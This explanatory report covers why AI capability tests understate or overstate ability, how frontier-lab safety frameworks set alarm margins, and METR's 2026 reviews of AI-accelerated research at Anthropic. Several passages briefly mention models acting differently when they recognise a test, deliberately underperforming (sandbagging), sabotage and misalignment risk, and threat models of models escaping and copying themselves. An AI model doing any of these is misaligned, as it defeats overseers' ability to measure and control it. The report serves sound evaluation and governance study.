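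The size of any general correction would also be a guess, because there are only a handful of independent cases of large underestimates. The data behind them are limited too. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample, only seven had public figures for both training computation and METR's time horizon. None of the closed models released in 2026 had a public estimate of training computation. METR's programme produced 52 of the sample's 71 measurements, so a fault in its tasks would affect nearly three-quarters of the evidence.

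A change in the test can make a correct forecast look wrong. METR replaced the first version of its time-horizon test, and Costa estimates that a doubling on the old version corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecaster who correctly predicted three doublings on the old scale, or growth by a factor of 8, would see growth by a factor of about 12 on the new scale and seem to have predicted too little. The estimate is based on seven models, and the true factor for each doubling could be from about 2.0 to 2.6.

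Low forecasts are open to criticism too. Astral Codex Ten objects to treating the flaws in a model like Cotra's as a reason to assume that nothing unusual will happen soon, since the flaws could just as easily mean that it will happen sooner than the model predicts. Cotra's 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. In a 2022 critique, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out the model's main fault, which was that it used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. Using a range for each would have made early dates more probable without shifting the whole forecast earlier.

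Cotra faced the same choice in August 2026, when milestones were arriving early. In January, Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Cotra was not convinced that the early milestones should automatically raise this number, because they were easy to specify, unlike the work of running a research laboratory.

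## Why tests can understate what a system can do

Forecasts of AI progress start from measurements of existing systems, and those measurements can also be too low. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, estimated the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The estimate was about 2 hours with AISI's earlier computing budget and about 14 hours with twenty times that budget, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

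### What a failed test shows

When a model fails a test, it fails with a particular prompt, particular tools and a particular computing budget. Costa makes this explicit by writing a score as, in simplified form,

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*.

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *p* is the prompt and the software around the model, *r* is the computing budget, *j* is the scoring procedure and *ε* is chance. The function *h* depends on the test and its version. Changing *p* or *r* may change the score even though *θ* stays the same.

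A system's capability is what it can do under the best known conditions, so a test result is a lower bound on it. If testers run a model in ten different ways and the best score is 40%, an eleventh way may do better, but a lower score wouldn't show that the model can't reach 40%. This doesn't hold if the 40% was not genuine, for example because the model had already seen the questions.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), many arguments that an AI system is safe assume that if a model does not show an ability in tests, it probably cannot cause harm with it. How plausible this is depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes prompting, tools, extra training and computing time.

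### Asking for the working

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known early example. The usual prompt at the time listed a few questions with their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the reasoning that led to each answer. One question asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. Before giving the answer, the new prompt showed that the cans hold 6 balls in total and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight such examples, a large model would write out its own reasoning before answering a new question.

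The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems stated in words.

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 (later version), 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-3 (later version), 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which made their answers worse. Anyone who had tried the method only on small models would have dismissed it.

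Wei and colleagues also tested why chain-of-thought prompting worked. When a model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or gave its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with the ordinary prompt. So neither extra computation alone nor recalling relevant facts explains the gain. The model seems to need the intermediate results already written out when it produces the answer.

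A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples were unnecessary. When they added "Let's think step by step" before the answer, GPT-3's score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of arithmetic problems. GPT-3 did not improve on questions that needed common sense more than calculation.

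Neither team had trained a new model, so the models already had the ability before anyone knew how to prompt for it. Finding the right prompt could also take luck. In an early experiment, two members of Wei's team could not write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. Kojima and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 12.7% on one set of yes-or-no questions with one way of asking for the final answer and 54.3% with another. The first score is far worse than guessing, so it can hardly reflect the model's ability.

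### Gains measured in training compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They looked up the score that a model trained with an amount of computing *C* reached with some improvement added. They then estimated the amount *C*′ that developers would have needed to reach the same score by training a larger model without the improvement, and divided *C*′ by *C* to get the gain.

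Researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and it then beat the largest version of GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so on these tests the tools helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computing.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
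|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on GSM8K | None | Up to 10 times |
| Agent software that plans, tests its code and tries again | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
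| Further training on examples of following instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any further training they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. People who can't afford to train a leading model can therefore sometimes make one much more capable.

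These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A larger training run helps with almost everything, while a calculator helps only with sums. Nobody knew how large the total gain would be if developers combined several improvements. The method also fails when the original model cannot do the task at all, because there is no baseline score to compare with.

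The gain from a particular technique can shrink as developers build it into their models. Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting in more recent models. But tools still made a large difference in *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark about judging scientific ideas, where letting models examine the evidence with tools raised accuracy on one family of tasks from near zero to about two-thirds.

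### Larger budgets

By 2026, a major limit in many tests was how long a model could work. Agents use tokens to reason, run commands and check results, and a test usually stops them at a fixed number. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve about another 8% of AISI's hacking tasks. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so many attackers could afford it.

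A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a hacking or software task grows roughly with the time a skilled person would take to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed a test that stopped at 10 million.

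A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated time horizons rose about 60% more steeply at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, as AISI had earlier estimated, it would double about every 2.9 months at the higher one (4.7/1.6). A forecaster who extended the lower-budget trend would underestimate future capabilities even if the pace of research stayed the same.

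Results on other kinds of tasks were mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with much more inference compute than published tests usually use.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
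| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two software tests gained little partly because their usual limits were already high. HealthBench is a clearer exception because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

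METR found that its own measurements were less sensitive to these choices. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither commercial product did significantly better than METR's simple agent software, which many people had suspected of holding models back. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead of the simple software 50.7% of the time and Codex 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

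These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may gain more. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems on four benchmarks, and all of them kept improving from 100,000 tokens to 100 million. But the gains shrank, and at the largest budgets, continuing a single run generally helped less than using the same number of extra tokens for fresh attempts would have.

### One success in a hundred attempts

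Suppose a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99^*n*. For ten attempts that is 90%, so the tester will usually conclude that the model can't do the task. Someone who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success. At $10 an attempt, those 500 attempts would cost $5,000.

Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 5% of cases (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). For 500 straight failures to be that likely, the success rate would have to be about 0.6%.

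Such low success rates do occur. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven attempts by a language model at a problem in arithmetic algebraic geometry, one of which was correct. Someone who saw only five of the attempts, chosen at random, would have a 6 in 11 chance of seeing only failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

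More attempts cannot give a model an ability it entirely lacks. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Greg Burnham chose ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in all its previous runs and gave it 100 more attempts at each, but it solved none. If GPT-5 had a 1% chance of success on every attempt, it would fail all 1,000 only about once in 23,000 times. This limit applied to the models of October 2025, and by September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath had reached 94%, according to Todd's review of AI forecasts.

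A rare success is useful only if somebody can recognise it. A hacker knows at once when an attack has worked, and a program such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct. But 500 attempts at a medical diagnosis may produce 500 opinions, with no way to tell which to trust. Taking the most common answer doesn't help when the right one appears only 1% of the time.

Even an accurate checker may not reliably identify the correct answer when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a system's attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 500 attempts, it will accept about five correct answers and about five wrong ones, so a user who picks one of them has only an even chance of being right. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a version of this problem in ten leading models, which often produced a correct solution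 among several attempts but failed to choose it.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam. This added 25.2 points to scores when the testers told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. The larger gain shows what the models could produce, but a user who doesn't already know the answers could not give them that feedback. Even the smaller gain is inflated, because a question counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

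Repeated attempts also help less when failure has consequences. If each failed attack carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out, a model with a 1% success rate per attempt will get in only about 17% of the time, even with no limit on attempts (0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05)).

### Tests that models outgrow

A test can also understate ability because it is too easy. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a model completes nearly all of them, the results cannot show whether it could also complete one that takes people forty hours. Researchers call such a test saturated.

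Small differences between high test scores can hide large differences in ability. On a test of 100 questions, scores of 97% and 99% differ by two questions, which may be luck. But if the scores are accurate, the second model makes a third as many mistakes as the first.

Tests of dangerous abilities become less informative once models saturate them. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* mentions AI models that score among the top 1% of entrants in a biology Olympiad. Some people took this as a sign that such models could soon help terrorists make a deadly virus, while others replied that the questions only test how well a model repeats what it has read. A low score would have been fairly reassuring, because someone who can't answer the questions is unlikely to manage the far harder work of making a virus. Once models score highly, the test shows little about whether they could help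 with that work, so testers need a harder one.

Faulty answer keys also lower scores. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found that about 6.5% of the official answers in MMLU, the exam benchmark, are wrong. If a model scores 90%, up to 6.5 of the 10 missing points may therefore come from errors in the key. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, so a score well above that would mean the model was giving some of the official wrong answers, perhaps from memory.

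Scoring software can also mark correct answers wrong. When METR compared agent software in early 2026, its scoring program rejected some because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. A researcher noticed this while reading through the failures and scored those runs again. Testers who only look at the total score would miss such errors.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the score may not reflect what they would do in ordinary use.

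### When tests overstate ability

Some errors make a model look better than it is. The simplest is contamination, where test questions or their solutions end up in the training data. SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, so a model may have read the solutions. As evidence of this, Margondai and colleagues report that models given only the description of a fault could name the file that contained it much more often in SWE-bench's projects than in others. They also cite an estimate that leaked solutions and weak automatic checks together inflated success rates several times over. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) recounts OpenAI's argument in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier.

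Code can pass every automatic check and still be unacceptable. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the checks, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. On that basis, a model that scored 80% would have solved about 40% of the problems to the maintainers' standard.

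METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that many AI-written pull requests that pass the benchmark's tests would not be merged, but it does not treat this as a limit on what the models could do. The AI systems had only one attempt, while a human programmer would have received comments and tried again. The same benchmark score can therefore overstate how useful a model's first attempt is and understate what the model could achieve with feedback.

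Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing the exact questions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many METR tasks are public. Most of those lasting between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are hacking exercises or machine-learning problems, and a company could easily train on similar ones. The paper doesn't show how much any company gained this way.

Access to a test does not always lead to higher scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 problems in its hardest tier, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the private problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%). The numbers are small, but there is no sign that access helped.

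Comparisons with people can also make a model look better than it is. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search the internet or consult colleagues, as they would in practice, so the test drew out the AI system's abilities much better than the physicians'.

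Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work, with clear instructions and a definite way to tell whether the result is right. Agents do better on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they rebuild existing programs, than on METR's own tasks. METR suggested that this might be because MirrorCode's tasks are tidier or because companies already train on similar problems. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for measurable features that would explain where agents do best and found little support for any of them, though its data were too limited to rule them out.

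METR's best-known time horizon is also for a 50% success rate, and few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. Toby Ord, in an analysis cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that METR's data fit a simple model in which the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task. In that case, an AI system that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes (600 × ln 0.99/ln 0.5 ≈ 8.7). This estimate is very uncertain because, at such high success rates, a few faulty tasks or scoring errors could account for most of the failures.

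## Oversight when some capabilities are unforeseen

AI companies rely on tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, even though the results can understate or overstate its abilities. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model.

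Underestimation can cause this procedure to fail. Nobody may have thought to name the ability, so nobody tests for it. Or the company may have named it but measured it badly, so a model crosses the threshold without anyone noticing.

### Abilities missing from the list

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI would track a risk only if it could measure the abilities behind it. That is sensible, since without a test nobody can tell when a threshold has been crossed, but it leaves out abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI put some of these on a separate list for further research, including acting independently over long periods and deliberately doing badly on tests.

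Companies also disagree about which capabilities to track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in the 2025 version of its framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

An ability can be on the list but defined too narrowly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate research and development. In a review that May, METR (2026) objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it automated all of it, and that Anthropic had not accounted for this in its argument. By October, METR estimated that AI was greatly speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

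In 2025, a model reached a level on a virology test that most experts had predicted for after 2030. This is an example of the other failure, in which a model has an ability that no one has measured.

### How early the alarm has to sound

A safety margin is the gap between the capability level that triggers a safeguard and the level believed to be dangerous. Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and the company tests them every six months. Between two tests, that length can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.83.

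Suppose also that better elicitation could double a model's test result. A model could then score just below the alarm in one test, and six months later its successor could be 2.83 × 2 ≈ 5.66 times as capable as that score showed. The alarm therefore has to be set at tasks of about 7 hours, which is 1/5.66, or about 18%, of the dangerous level.

In general, if *t* is the time between tests, *d* is the doubling time and *e* is the factor by which elicitation could raise the result, the alarm should sound at

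1 / (2^(*t*/*d*) × *e*)

of the dangerous level.

| Ability doubles every | Tests run every | Elicitation could multiply the result by | Alarm, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 | 18% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 | 30% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 | 42% |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2 | 6% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 2 | 18% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 7 | 5% |

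If progress doubles in speed, the company must test twice as often to keep the same margin. But frequent testing can't make up for poor elicitation. Even a company that tested continuously would have to set the alarm at 50% if better elicitation could double the result. The factor of 7 in the last row is the one AISI found for hacking tasks when it raised the computing budget.

The formula also assumes that safeguards can be installed immediately. If they take two months to install, the alarm in the original example has to sound at 12.5% instead of 18%.

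A wide margin is expensive because the company may pay for safeguards long before they are needed. If better elicitation turned out to add nothing, models that set off the alarm at 18% of the dangerous level would need another 2.5 doublings, or ten months, to become dangerous. The calculation also needs a scale on which "twice as capable" is meaningful, such as task length rather than a percentage score on an exam.

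### What the frameworks require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It comes closest to the calculation above because it requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, but it doesn't specify the size of the margin.

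| Framework and version | Margin | Testing or reporting | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests should trigger safeguards a factor of 6 in effective computing power early | Every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and every three months | No dates required |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For AI research, expected progress counts as well as observed progress | Risk reports every three to six months | The company must judge whether it expects a doubling in pace |
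| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed number | Before major releases and other large changes, with no fixed calendar | No dates required |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | An alert when a model might reach a critical level before the next tests | Regularly, and when a model might be exceptionally capable | Judging likely abilities before and during training, where appropriate |
| EU code, July 2025 | Required, with no fixed number | Lighter tests at chosen points, and updated reports at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | Estimates of when a company's models will pass the highest risk level reached so far |

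The reporting interval for Anthropic comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's old factor of 6 measured computing power rather than ability, although it is close to the 5.66 in the example. A model's ability at a task can rise much faster than its size, as happened with GPT-3 and addition.

Google DeepMind's rule is right to base the alert level on what could happen before the next test. The May 2024 version aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. The 2025 version says only "regularly", which makes it harder for outsiders to work out how large the alert's margin has to be.

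The EU code lets companies give their estimates as ranges or probability distributions, so someone could later score their accuracy. It names four risks that every company must assess and requires companies to search for others, including through open-ended tests for unexpected abilities. Such a search can't be guaranteed to find every risk, but the requirement at least makes companies responsible for looking beyond the four.

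### METR's reviews, from May to October

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside judgement of safety can depend on capability estimates. The February report had claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were saturated, so the judgement relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. In its updated review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

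METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also based its confidence in the same model partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it.

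Anthropic published its next report in August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims that people did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before, because models had saturated the best tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses several limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

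METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that the risk from the July models was low, but mainly because their capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

An assurance that a model is safe because it can't do much harm weakens with each improvement to the model, and nobody knows when it will stop holding. If testers underestimated the model, the assurance was never sound. An assurance based on good safeguards could last longer.

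This review was also fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### A factor of 1.97

METR's next assessment was much more extensive. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data, and took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

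Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for how much AI has accelerated the company's own research. Anthropic crosses it if two conditions hold. First, the company must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the work. Second, the automation of research, rather than a faster increase in computing power, must be a plausible cause.

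Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but one that was still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

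The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. METR's main analysis used a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that it may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

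A company that acts only when its best estimate of the factor reaches 2 therefore has no margin for error. If the true factor is 2 and the estimate is unbiased, the estimate will be below 2 about half the time.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

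METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Cotra calculates how much AI must be helping each researcher. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as methods, so to double the overall pace, researchers would have to improve their methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so labour has to become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra guesses that the factor had reached about 10 by the autumn.

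In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since the programmers in its first trial had thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. But if Cotra's model is roughly right, individual productivity should rise severalfold before the overall pace doubles, so a company that measured individual productivity properly would get an earlier warning.

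The result surprised many of the people whose job is to watch for it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Davidson (2026) admits in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had given a figure of at least 1.5.

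Part of the explanation is that outsiders could see only released models. Judging from those models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Scores from unreleased models made that much less plausible. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by 20 November progress was also becoming harder to measure.

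### Anthropic's response and Google DeepMind's account

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

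On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expected progress gives the company some margin, because it doesn't have to wait for an uncertain measurement to reach 2. But it also makes the threshold depend on the company's forecasts, so a company that underestimates its next model will cross the threshold late.

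Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, because since February 2026 its policy has contained no promise to slow or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps if a threshold was badly chosen, but it also lets a company continue past a threshold that was right.

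Google DeepMind described its progress differently. According to Decrypt, it reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its work, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed an unusually high score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

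The two statements from Google DeepMind can both be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing much of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. The comparison with Anthropic is harder to interpret because each company uses its own index. A slower pace at Google DeepMind also would not show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

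The *International AI Safety Report*, a review written by experts from many countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence may be too late to prevent harm.

The best argument for acting early is that failing to prevent a harm can be much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. Suppose a harm would be 20 times as large as the burden of the precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of the harm is above 5%, so someone who puts the chance at 10% should take it even though the harm probably won't happen. Legislative delay strengthens the argument, because work on a law that takes two years to pass and apply has to start two years before the law is needed.

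None of this requires forecasts to be too low. Bias matters only near the break-even point, for example when a forecaster says 3% and the true chance is 6%. Grey and Segerie's stronger claim, that abilities emerging faster than experts expect leave safety measures "consistently behind the curve", does depend on bias. If forecasts of dates were unbiased and governments timed their measures to the median, the measures would be late only about half the time.

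If forecasts were unbiased, governments that prepared for the median date would still be late half the time. That is unacceptable for a serious danger, so they should prepare for dates well before the median. But unbiased forecasts would remove the argument that the danger must be closer than the best forecast suggests. Many precautions would also come years too early, which favours measures that are cheap and easy to reverse.

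### Pacing development

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to give overseers more time. In June, Anthropic published a report arguing that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development and disclosing that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

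Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September and outlined legislation in November. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

The best argument for pacing comes from the safety-margin formula, in which the margin depends on the number of doublings between tests. If AI speeds up AI research but not the people who check it, each test covers a larger jump. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months. Adding a three-month wait that could not overlap with other work would stretch this to seven months, reducing the pace to 57% of what it was.

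Cotra warns that the speed-up could compound, in which case a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is less sure. He thinks the evidence rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would hold back AI research, but that it could still do so later.

The main objection to a slowdown is that it helps whoever does not join. If one company waits and its rivals don't, the most capable model may belong to somebody less careful. Amodei makes a related argument for staying at the frontier, that a company there has far more influence on how the others behave. The White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

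Rules that depend on the observed speed of progress work equally well if forecasts are unbiased, since they apply only when progress is actually fast. A general pause starting today is harder to defend, because its supporters would have to show that the danger is likely enough, on unbiased forecasts, to justify losing the benefits of AI in the meantime.

### Building resilience

Arvind Narayanan, who expects people to adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities improve, prefers to strengthen society's defences. In the 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discussed when such defences would be enough. Narayanan would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, so that safety does not depend on either being difficult.

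His best argument is that if a policy of keeping all dangerous systems out of the world fails, people will face a very capable system without having practised on a weak one. If weaker systems spread first, defenders can find and fix vulnerabilities as the threat grows. This approach doesn't require a list of AI abilities, because defences such as better screening of orders for biological materials would also help against someone who used no AI.

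Cotra objects that the warning may not come. AI companies could use their best systems mainly to improve AI, so outsiders would see little until the systems were very powerful. Cotra asked what Narayanan would do if a trial found that AI could already help high-school students make a deadly virus. He said he would prefer to control access to materials, but could accept some form of pause if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the ability from attackers. A pause would not do that if openly available models were just as good.

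Cotra and Narayanan agreed more about transparency. Cotra described a hypothetical case in which a look inside the companies showed AI systems gaining authority over broad areas of work, reaching the level of team leaders and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

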